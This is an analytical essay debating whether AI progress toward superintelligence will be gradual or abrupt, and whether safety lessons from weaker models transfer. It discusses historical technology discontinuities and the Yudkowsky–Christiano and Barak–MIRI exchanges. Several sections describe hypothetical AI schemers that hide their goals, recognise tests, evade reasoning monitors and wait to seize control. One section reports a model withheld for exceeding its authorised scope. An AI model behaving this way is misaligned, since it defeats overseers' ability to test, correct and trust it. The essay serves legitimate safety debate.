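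The transition to AGI could be more abrupt if AI's skills are uneven. By the time a driverless car is safe enough to replace a human driver, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become much safer. But people can often use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with navigation software, though a human who is steering can't easily benefit from a computer's quick reactions. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if replacing people with machines had caused past jumps that it overlooked, or if AGI were especially hard to combine with human work.

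Ships, guns and most other technologies have thresholds, and the base rate already reflects this, so showing that AI has them too doesn't meet the gradualists' demand. A particular threshold could meet that demand if there were evidence that AI would cross it quickly and that systems just short of it would have had little effect. The reactor example shows that such thresholds are possible but leaves open whether intelligence has one.

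### Unused hardware and knowledge

A new method can also have a sudden effect if the resources it needs are already available. Shulman and Anders Sandberg have argued that this could happen with computing hardware. If the world has far more hardware than a new algorithm needs to beat existing systems, the algorithm can reach its full potential immediately. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human evolution. Nobody could make an early human's brain a hundred times larger, but a company that has built a working artificial mind might give it a hundred times as many chips.

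For example, suppose a new method uses computing power three times as efficiently as the old one. If developers were already using all the suitable hardware, they gain a factor of three. If the old method could use only 1% of that hardware and the new one can use all of it, they gain a factor of 300, because they also put 100 times as much hardware to use.

AI Impacts describes a version of this argument based on the stages of development. Searching for a good AGI design probably takes much more computing than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. So when the search succeeds, there should be enough hardware to train and run a vast number of systems. The group gives the same reply as it does to the argument about copying software, but says it may have failed to understand a stronger form of the argument.

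Human knowledge could make a jump possible in the same way as spare hardware. One contributor to an online discussion of Christiano's essay observed that an AGI would have found it hard to take over the Stone Age world, which had few tools to use, and would find it much easier today. The contributor then imagined copies of their own mind at age 12 spending 1,000 subjective years reading the whole internet. The copies probably wouldn't produce much of value, but copies made at 19 might produce a great deal, because they would be better at planning, dividing up the work and telling good information from bad. If there is a sharp boundary between these two levels of ability, a small improvement in learning ability could let an AI use most of what humanity has written down.

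The contributor offered this only as a possibility. Existing language models weaken it somewhat, because they have already learned from enormous amounts of text and still lack many adult abilities. Later systems therefore won't be the first to draw on this stock. But if existing models have learned only shallow patterns, as Yudkowsky believed in 2021, most of the value may remain to be gained.

Spare resources determine how large a jump would be if something else, such as a new algorithm, suddenly made them usable, but they aren't a separate reason to expect one. Gradualists can also point out that a crowded industry leaves little useful hardware idle.

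### Which curve to watch

Yudkowsky objects to the gradualists' method because history always contains some smooth curve, but people often identify it only afterwards. He joked that if AI ended the world, someone would fit a line to the previous three years and say that events had followed the trend. He also argues that even people who choose the right curve may not know what will happen when it reaches a given level.

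Yudkowsky gave the example of the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought the projection of computing power was excellent but the conclusions about AI were worthless, because you can't tell from computing power when someone will find the right algorithms. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the cheap computer to be the relevant one, which would put human-level AI around 2030. The same curve therefore gave forecasts 20 years apart, depending on which computer a reader thought was relevant.

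AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was the main test case in the 2021 exchange. Yudkowsky said it had plainly broken the trend. Christiano said that Go programs had gained about one "stone" of strength a year from 1980 to 2015. The best programs of 2012 played at the level of strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one stone due to more computing during play, so it was close to the trend on this measure.

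Yudkowsky wondered whether someone had picked stones as the unit of Go strength in hindsight because they made progress look predictable. Going from strong amateur to top professional in four years had seemed like an enormous leap to him. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by a stone he meant a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points.

He first estimated that DeepMind's next, stronger system was five or six years ahead of the trend. When he redid the calculation in Elo points, he found that it was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He then subtracted something for extra hardware and for ratings that were probably inflated, which brought the figure down to between seven and nine years, but his final guess was about ten.

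So his estimate roughly doubled during one conversation, although the system and its published results hadn't changed. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that trend lines are more flexible than they look. Ten years is also roughly the threshold above which AI Impacts considers jumps rare. The group hadn't investigated AlphaZero when it wrote its list, but it said a substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already been trying to improve, would make it expect more jumps around AGI. Go comes close to meeting that condition, though gradualists can still say that few people had been working on it before DeepMind arrived with far more money.

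Chess partly supports their explanation. It had attracted much more effort than Go, and the ratings of chess programs rose more steadily. Christiano asked Yudkowsky where he would expect jumps in the chess record. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would steepen around Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and again with DeepMind's programs, but he said he had no strong opinion. He did predict that AI would cross the range from weak to exceptional human performance faster in later fields, as he thought it had in Go compared with chess.

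Forecasts at the time were mixed. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed. Shulman had bet on AlphaGo, partly because of the earlier trend in Go and DeepMind's greatly increased spending. So the trend helped at least one person predict the result, although he also knew the result of AlphaGo's earlier match against Fan Hui.

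Benchmark scores are easier to predict than their consequences. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-4 might score exactly on trend and yet not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman answered that people's impressions of language models had so far tracked the benchmarks closely, and he expected this to continue. But because the trends had held while compute grew by eight or nine orders of magnitude, he was confident that they would hold for about two more, not for another ten.

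Christiano's broader reply was that an unpredictable future doesn't favour Yudkowsky's prediction in particular. Even if nobody knows which curve matters, a sudden takeover by AI is a very specific thing to expect. This seems right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the usual curves aren't the relevant ones, and gives a jump a 20% chance if they aren't and a 5% chance if they are. Their overall probability of a jump is 9.5%. Doubt about the curves is a good reason to avoid very low probabilities, but gradualists ask for a specific reason to expect a jump, and this doubt doesn't provide one.

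Christiano repeatedly pressed Yudkowsky to bet on something that would happen before the decisive moment, and they eventually agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had trouble finding other bets because both expected most existing trends to continue in the short run. Yudkowsky said the world would begin to look a little more like Christiano's picture if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be about 20 times as probable on Christiano's view as on his own. Shulman said a sudden break in AI performance on programming or university-level mathematics, caused by one discovery far more important than the transformer, would point toward Yudkowsky's view.

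## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments should stop companies from building one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long been pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in 2022 a MIRI co-founder announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

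Some reviewers argued that the book's conclusion depends on a sudden jump in capability. Without one, they said, researchers could learn how to make powerful AI safe by practising on weaker AI. The book's defenders replied that the conclusion doesn't need a jump. The two sides disagree about whether findings and safety methods established on weaker systems transfer to stronger ones.

### Why transfer might be smooth

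If AI companies build a long series of systems, each slightly more capable than the one before, researchers can test their safety methods on each system and correct the failures before moving on to the next. They only have to cope with the difference between neighbouring generations, rather than the whole gap between a chatbot and a superintelligence, and small differences usually have small effects. Anyone who says the methods will fail at superintelligence should therefore explain where in the series they will break and why nobody would notice beforehand. This applies the gradualists' argument about the burden of proof to safety methods instead of capability.

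Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote in his response to the book that he expects a continuum of models from several companies, with no single point at which one becomes a superintelligence. He expects AI to equal a top human hacker before it equals a top hacking team, and a top team before the best government agency, with noticeable gaps in between. Meanwhile, people would be using the same AI to improve their defences. In the book's story, an AI becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique (a method for making an AI pursue what its developers intend) could work one day and fail completely after a run like that.

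In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Will MacAskill added that AI will help researchers. He imagines people first learning to align or control an AI slightly weaker than AGI, then working with it on AGI, and then working with both on AGI's successor. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when a vast amount of AI labour could go into safety and researchers could see much better what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He expects this period to be short, with several years' worth of progress in a single year, but he still thinks it is misguided to say that a gradual build-up has little value.

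Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, we will have more than one shot at aligning superintelligence. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there is only one shot depends on the assumption that existing AI is too different from superintelligence to teach us anything. She complains that they give fast takeoff only two sentences in the introduction and never defend it.

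The argument for smooth transfer can hold even if no method lasts. If a method loses 5% of its effectiveness with each new generation of AI, it keeps only about 36% after 20 generations. Researchers could avoid this decline by repairing the method each time, but they can only repair failures they notice. The argument therefore depends on whether failures remain visible as AI becomes more capable.

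### A line that slow progress also crosses

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers have to do all their testing in the first period, while an AI is too weak to overpower humanity or resist changes to its goals. Their methods then have to work in the second period, when an AI must never try to kill us, because it would succeed.

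In online material for the book, they compare this with making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Making him the pretend dictator of a town first, to see whether he abuses his power, would be a poor test because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the real job. If he behaved well, he might be a good man, or he might be waiting to abuse his power until he had an army.

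Bensinger used a similar example to explain why gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. A general who receives only one new soldier a day will eventually have enough to stage a coup, even though his army grows smoothly. His loyalty when he had 50 soldiers is little evidence of what he will do with 50,000. Bensinger also compared a gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

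Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if capability grows relatively slowly. He points out that the AIs in the book's story can't improve themselves much and don't become vastly superintelligent until humanity has already lost power. Yudkowsky and Soares chose this story to show that their argument doesn't need an explosion. Zvi agrees in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and says that Collier's criticism felt like "arguing with a phantom".

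The post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* puts this another way. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) Suppose an alignment method seems to work on every model so far, but the models have been hiding their real aims for some time. When a company runs the first version that could take over, that version does so. The company experiences a discontinuity, though the AI's abilities and aims haven't changed suddenly.

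On the third view, lessons from weaker systems may not carry over because there is a break in what an AI can gain by misbehaving. Pointing to a specific break seems a better answer to the smooth-transfer argument than a general warning that the future may be different. But this answer only applies to an AI that wants something its developers don't, understands its situation, and is patient enough to wait. The break makes no special difference to an AI that behaves well for some other reason.

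One participant in the online discussion made this point with a deliberately trivial example. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the conditions rarely differ in a way that affects it. So we can't judge how likely an AI is to fail in the exact conditions that matter just from being unable to test it in them. We also need a reason to think that the difference in conditions affects the AI's behaviour. We have such a reason for Bob and the general, because we know that people sometimes want power and hide that they want it. Whether trained AI systems will be like this is an open question.

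### Three claims about continuity

People who say that AI progress will be continuous may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Capability is continuous: each generation can do slightly more than the last.
2. Behaviour is continuous in capability: a slightly more capable system behaves only slightly differently.
3. Errors are correctable after the line: if an AI that could overpower humanity turns out to have the wrong goals, people can still fix it.

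At best, the history of technology supports the view that capability grows continuously. The argument that lessons from weaker systems carry over smoothly also depends on behaviour changing continuously, or at least in ways that researchers notice in time. Collier's conclusion that we get more than one chance holds only if errors can be corrected, or if a long series of informative failures comes before the point where they can't.

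An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its capabilities grow continuously. A participant in the discussion of Barak's response described a simple model in which an AI estimates its own chance of taking over. The estimate rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act when it reaches some threshold, say 23%. The AI behaves perfectly for 22 days, then commits fully to a takeover on day 23. Its abilities didn't jump, and someone extrapolating from its behaviour over the first 22 days would have predicted no takeover attempt.

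Testers could try to trigger the attempt early. Suppose they can trick the AI into overestimating its chance of success by five points. It then acts on day 18, when it thinks its chance is 23% but it is really 18%. The testers learn what they wanted to know, but they run an 18% risk of losing everything. If they could fool it by 20 points, it would act on day 3 and the risk would be only 3%. How useful such tests are therefore depends on how thoroughly people can deceive an AI about its situation, and deceiving it probably gets harder as it becomes more capable.

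Barak objects to this picture of a single calculating AI because there will be many copies and several companies' models, and some will misjudge their chances and get caught. If each of 100 copies had an independent 1% chance of acting too early, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. This is a good reply if the copies' mistakes are independent, but copies of one model share their training, so they may all misjudge the situation or all judge it correctly.

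Behaviour can also change without any scheming (pretending to share the developers' aims while pursuing others). Developers usually train an AI to score well on an imperfect measure of what they want. A better score tends to mean better behaviour when training is light, but with much heavier training the AI may find unintended ways to raise its score while its behaviour gets worse. Another participant gave this as a reason to expect some alignment methods to stop working at larger scale. This is a fairly ordinary failure, though, and Barak could reasonably reply that researchers would see it happening.

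A change in how developers build AI could have a similar effect. Suppose a company monitors its models by reading their written reasoning, and its next model reasons without words. The safety team would lose its main tool, even if the model were exactly as capable as forecasters expected from the old trend. Barak suggests that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, we should expect it later and worry less about current methods. A critic replied that either scaling up or new ideas could lead to superintelligence, and that a new idea could arrive at any time. The critic seems right that needing a new idea doesn't guarantee a long wait.

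Continuous behaviour, in turn, doesn't imply that errors are correctable. An AI might have slightly wrong goals, and its more capable successor might have goals that are wrong by the same amount. The weaker AI would mostly do helpful things, because helping people is the best way it has to achieve its goals. The stronger AI would have more options, and some of them would achieve its goals better without any people around. The method used to set their goals would have worked equally well on both AIs, but the same small error would have much worse consequences in the stronger one.

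### How many tries gradual progress allows

Barak expects that if alignment fails, it will fail many times, with the harm growing from one failure to the next, long before anything kills everyone. He doesn't claim that AI will be safe by default, and humanity might still ignore the warnings. In that case, he says, we would have failed despite having many chances.

His opponents mostly accept that there will be many failures, but they disagree about whether an early failure counts as an attempt at the real problem. One participant described aligning superintelligence as a repeated game that you can lose only once. A company aligns one superintelligence, then a smarter one the following year, and then another. It has more time to improve its methods between rounds, but its past successes don't help if it fails.

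The total risk depends less on how many systems are built than on whether each is safer than the last. Suppose each new system beyond the line has a 5% chance of causing a permanent disaster. After ten systems, the total chance is about 40%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each system, the total never reaches 10%, however many systems follow. Barak's position therefore requires that learning reduce the danger faster than growing capability increases it. Gradual progress makes this easier by allowing more time to learn, but doesn't guarantee it.

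The line between AIs that can take over and AIs that can't is probably not sharp. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try because it expects a more powerful rival to replace it. If it failed, people would have an unmistakable warning and a real example to study. Harms accepts that a weaker AGI's failed takeover attempt might provide something useful. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier suggested that the crux is whether gradual progress means people get more than one chance.

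Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over depends more on how fast AI progresses than on how smoothly. Suppose companies release a new generation every six months. If AI takes two years to go from a 1% chance of successful takeover to a 95% chance, about four generations fall in between, and some of them may try and fail. If it takes three months, there may be none. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous. But he expects it to be so fast that no AI will seize its developer's data centre, cause some trouble and get caught before another AI succeeds in taking over. If he expected such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think we had several chances to learn.

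An AI between the two extremes might also never reveal itself because, as Yudkowsky argued about concealment, it would expect people to catch it and shut it down. It might instead keep quiet and try to pass its goals on to the next generation through the training data it produces. Barak finds this implausible because the AI would have to care only about an eventual takeover and identify with models that don't exist yet. In this scenario, even an AI that already controlled a decent-sized company and had goals of its own would pretend to be perfectly loyal for its successor's sake.

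Barak's objection is strong against the idea that every AI will wait, because existing systems are unreliable at nearly everything and it would be odd if they were flawless at concealment. It is weaker against the idea that the most capable AIs will wait, because those would have become good at concealment. Some early failures therefore seem likely, but the failures people see may come mostly from systems that are worse at hiding than the ones they eventually need to worry about.

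He also doubts that "taking over" is well defined. Would it be enough for an AI to control one company, or North Korea, which most countries don't want to confront because it has nuclear weapons? A vague boundary can still be real, just as a person can go bald without any single hair making the difference. But the vagueness helps Barak's case somewhat, because there may be many partial losses of control, and people could recover from some of them.

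### Insufficient evidence and useless evidence

Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares believe that studying current AI can't teach us anything about superintelligence. Bensinger, following a point made by Joe Collman, calls this a common misreading. He says Yudkowsky and Soares consider the work insufficient, not irrelevant. Engineers can learn a great deal from simulations and test flights and still lose a rocket because of something they could only have discovered in flight. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing on Mars. Until a spacecraft enters the Martian atmosphere, its builders have only approximated the conditions in tests, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its builders didn't anticipate everything.

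Barak noted that the book describes accidents in spacecraft and nuclear reactors but not the many spacecraft and reactors that worked. His point doesn't answer the argument about a first attempt that has to succeed, but it matters for estimating how often such attempts fail. Engineers have succeeded at difficult things they couldn't fully test. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but add that those engineers had strong theories of what they were building, and that AI researchers lack such theories.

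We can make the difference between insufficient and useless evidence exact. Suppose, for illustration, that before testing we give a new AI an 80% chance of being aligned, a 10% chance of being an impatient schemer and a 10% chance of being a patient one. Testers would catch an impatient schemer 90% of the time but would never catch a patient one, and an aligned AI would always pass. Now suppose the AI passes every test.

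| | Before testing | After passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 80% | 88% |
| Impatient schemer | 10% | 1% |
| Patient schemer | 10% | 11% |

The tests were worth doing, since they cut the total risk from 20% to 12%. But nearly all the remaining risk comes from the patient schemer, and more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it, because a patient schemer is as likely to pass them as an aligned AI. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a different method, such as reliably reading an AI's thoughts or making it believe that it could take over.

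Yudkowsky and Soares accept that both might work in principle. They say that either would depend on a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it changes as it becomes superintelligent, and that researchers could fully test that theory only by giving an AI the real opportunity. This seems right, but studying many generations could make one theory much more credible than another even if the last step remained untested.

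The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful than MIRI about studying scheming in advance, but he explained how it could go badly. In his scenario, AIs above a certain capability level can reliably hide their scheming, and takeover only becomes possible at a far higher level. Researchers can study schemers below the first level, but their methods have to work all the way up to the second. An AI just below the first level would be the most informative, but researchers would often miss it. And if a method appeared to remove scheming, they couldn't be sure it hadn't just made the AI slightly better at hiding it. He calls this situation relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible.

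MacAskill's main reply is to ask how anyone who thinks the evidence is merely insufficient can be so sure it will stay insufficient, even with help from near-human AI and extra time gained by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. In 2025 he put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts. He favours many partial measures, including ways of slowing an intelligence explosion, over a plan that relies on a worldwide halt. Buck Shlegeris made a related complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. In Zvi's summary, Shlegeris expects the world to change in important ways before superintelligence is built, and these changes might affect whether everyone dies.

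Bensinger doubts that AI assistance would change much. An AI asked to solve alignment might be as stumped as we are, confidently wrong, or visibly making no progress. An AI clever enough to solve the problem might also realise that helping was not in its interest. He thinks researchers will mostly find shallow patches, which remove a particular misbehaviour without fixing its cause. His example is a model that follows its rules until users switch to Portuguese.

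MacAskill seems right that "insufficient" doesn't establish that disaster is nearly certain. In the table, the risk remaining after testing is 12%, and other starting figures would raise or lower it. But the third view does establish that a good record below the line can leave substantial risk, whether or not progress is smooth. Bensinger made a similar point when he said that you wouldn't put your family on a plane with even a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

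### What successive generations have shown

The oldest example in the exchange supports the view that lessons carry over smoothly. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for a persona called Sydney, which flew into a jealous rage at a journalist after failing to break up his marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show how strangely AI can turn out. Collier replied that developers have since learned to prevent this quite well, because openly hostile behaviour was vanishingly rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. Barak similarly mentioned Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described in September 2025 as both its most capable and its most aligned model. But Collier agrees that methods that worked on a 2023 model shouldn't be expected to scale to far more capable and independent systems.

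These are observations of how models behave when people are using or testing them, so their reliability depends on the tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. Most tests assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and this assumption becomes less safe as the model recognises tests more often.

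A tenfold rise within one run shows that a property that safety testing depends on can change a great deal without a new generation of AI. It doesn't show that the model wanted to deceive anyone, since an honest model could also recognise a test. We also can't infer from one run how high the figure would go in a superintelligence. But the rise does make the patient schemer in the table somewhat easier to imagine, because an AI can't behave differently in tests unless it can recognise them.

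Barak cited a paper on scheming that he co-wrote as evidence that researchers can observe the problem and work on it. But one of his co-authors expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default as models become more aware of their situation and receive more safety training, which will look like progress whether or not it is. Companies will also have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they see without fixing its cause. Kokotajlo likewise expects apparent alignment to improve while the kinds of misalignment that tests can't detect may be getting worse.

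Results from OpenAI's 2026 models suggest that safety doesn't improve automatically with each generation. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short in alignment tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

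Both sides can claim some support from this. A monitoring method that worked on one generation worked less well on the next, as you would expect if transfer is imperfect. But the decline was gradual enough for OpenAI to notice, and the company caught the later model's problems before releasing it to the public, which is how Barak says things should go. The results are weaker evidence about a system that could hide its failures, because a company can report only the failures it sees. If reasoning keeps becoming harder to monitor, developers will be losing one of the few kinds of evidence that might distinguish a patient schemer from an aligned AI.

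The best recent evidence for MacAskill's chain of AI helpers is an August 2026 study in which Anthropic gave automated researchers ten failures in AI behaviour to work on, and they mitigated all ten. This counts against Bensinger's prediction that such systems would be stumped or make no progress, at least for problems already identified. If AI can do this work cheaply, researchers could repair their methods much more often as capability grows.

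Ten successes out of ten is a small sample. Even if the ten failures had been picked at random from all those that matter, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with automated researchers being unable to mitigate about a quarter of the total. They can't have been picked at random, because researchers can only target failures they know about. Mitigating a failure may also mean making it rarer without removing the cause, which is Bensinger's worry about patches. The study is therefore evidence that visible failures will get fixed, but much weaker evidence about the hidden ones, on which the third view depends.

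Barak's critics named some results that would change their expectations. One wanted companies to hold off on making models more capable until the models' failure rates on existing safety tests were close to zero, with almost no lying in their written reasoning and no deleted codebases. The same person also suggested a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards. Another participant warned against the first proposal, because researchers who concentrate on driving a failure rate to zero will treat any fall in the rate as progress. Complete understanding of a small model would be harder to fake, and it would test whether researchers can explain why a model behaves well, not just observe that it does.

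## How often past technologies have jumped

The gradualist argument depends on a base rate, and two investigations provide figures for it. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for jumps in the records of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, took an existing list of 50 technologies and judged whether each had ever jumped. AI Impacts measured its jumps more carefully, but Sempere's sample is better suited to estimating how common jumps are.

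### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. The suggestions came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, responses to a bounty, and Google Images searches for abrupt graphs. For each technology they examined, the researchers chose one or more measures and looked for jumps in the record figures. They have not started or not finished examining about fifty of the suggestions.

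*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 case studies (its summary gives 38 trends, but its introduction gives 37). Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and 12 had at least one that was both larger than a century's progress and robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend. There were 88 jumps in total, of which 14 were large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, because some events caused jumps in more than one trend.

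| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
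| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

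Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but this is a loose upper bound, not a base rate, because the researchers searched for jumps. Four of the ten events concern crossing the Atlantic, which suggests that the list depends heavily on where they looked. They may also have missed some jumps, because they examined some trends over fairly short periods.

A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths, which had begun their fastest fall slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Doctors already had a treatment that worked, though it was terrible to take. The printing press changed the growth rate of book production, but the record is too noisy for AI Impacts to count a robust jump. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common.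 Her team had found many of them without particularly looking for them there.

### Nuclear weapons, the Atlantic flight and the *Great Eastern*

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other reasonable trend lines still give more than 3,000. Nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy, splitting atomic nuclei, which releases vastly more energy than rearranging chemical bonds, so even a crude nuclear bomb was far more powerful per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

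People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have the chain reaction in mind, as Yudkowsky does. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the jump in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy and had nothing to do with the chain reaction. The record of explosives is therefore poor evidence about how often technologies cross thresholds like the one at which a reactor's chain reaction becomes self-sustaining.

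The cost of explosive power didn't clearly jump. AI Impacts roughly estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 a ton for TNT itself in 1920. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds that the two kinds of explosive cost about the same to make during the war. But it estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. Measured by cost, the bomb looks like several years of very fast progress.

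The cost figures give gradualists some support, but the reason nobody built a bomb earlier gives them less. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible. As soon as governments took the possibility seriously, they considered it worth a significant fraction of national income. This illustrates Bensinger's point that a market can't account for undiscovered physics.

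The jump in transatlantic speed came from steady progress in aeroplanes, not from a surprise. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept gaining speed and range while liners improved slowly. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, which added more than a decade of steady gains in aircraft speed to the transatlantic record all at once. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) gives their speed as 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the trend.

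Grace finds the same mechanism in the first intercontinental missile. An unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so any missile that could do it was bound to be much faster than aeroplanes. Someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons. Such events are the best historical support for the claim that smooth progress on one measure can produce a jump on another. Observers can also predict these jumps if they know about the threshold and are watching the technology that is still below it.

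AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This seems a fair substitute, because three years earlier the world's largest ship was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. The jump of about 400 years shrinks to about 11 years at most when measured against a hyperbola, which fits the navy's ships better. That curve reaches infinite size in about 1869, and the *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858.

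Measured by length, the jump was about 41 years. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an earlier work by Sempere, found that no later ship exceeded the ship's length until 1899. So the same ship counts as a jump of 400, 40 or 11 years, depending on what we measure and which curve we fit.

New techniques, such as an iron double hull, helped make the ship possible, but its size also seems to have been a bad business decision. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, designed it for a passenger trade to the Far East that never had enough passengers. Its cargo holds never filled, and its first American voyage brought in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000. The Paris Gun may be a similar case. It fired a small shell about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knows of was about one mile. The German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Perhaps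 engineers could have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had thought it worthwhile.

Nuclear weapons are the most worrying precedent for AI because a jump in raw power gave their owners an enormous advantage. The *Great Eastern* is the least worrying because it barely changed shipping, despite being five or six times larger than its rivals. Counting each as one large jump hides this difference. A base rate for decisive jumps would leave out several of the ten events, so it would be lower than the rate for large jumps in general.

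### Where the jumps were

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they matched what people wanted from the technology. Sixteen measured product features, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six measured something close to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Those six had only two jumps in total, both smaller than a century of progress.

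This is what the gradualist view predicts, since it holds that jumps are rare on the measures people care about most. But six trends are a small sample. Even if 39% of all such measures had large jumps, a sample of six would have about a 5% chance of including none. The history of Atlantic crossings adds a little support. From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and the record improved in small steps with only one jump, of ten years. AI Impacts suggests that crossing speed received less attention in the age of flight, when the jumps were larger.

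Any of these counts is hard to apply to AI, because they measure jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and most of the trends were slow. The first nuclear weapon was about 2,250 times better than the best chemical explosive, or roughly 11 doublings. Explosives had taken a thousand years to double twice, so 11 doublings equaled thousands of years of progress. On an AI measure that doubles annually, an equally large improvement would be a jump of about ten years, barely enough to count as moderate. The 1919 flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, and the same improvement on that AI measure would be a jump of two years at most.

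A hundred-year jump on that AI measure would require an improvement by a factor of about 10^30. Jumps that large will be rare in AI almost regardless of how AI progresses, so their rarity in other technologies is not very informative. A more useful base rate would be how often a technology improves tenfold or a thousandfold in one step.

The same arithmetic makes some causes of jumps less likely in AI. In a 2020 discussion, one participant imagined a secret project that had spent about $1 trillion when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending on computing was then growing so quickly that even a project ten thousand times as expensive would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

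### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

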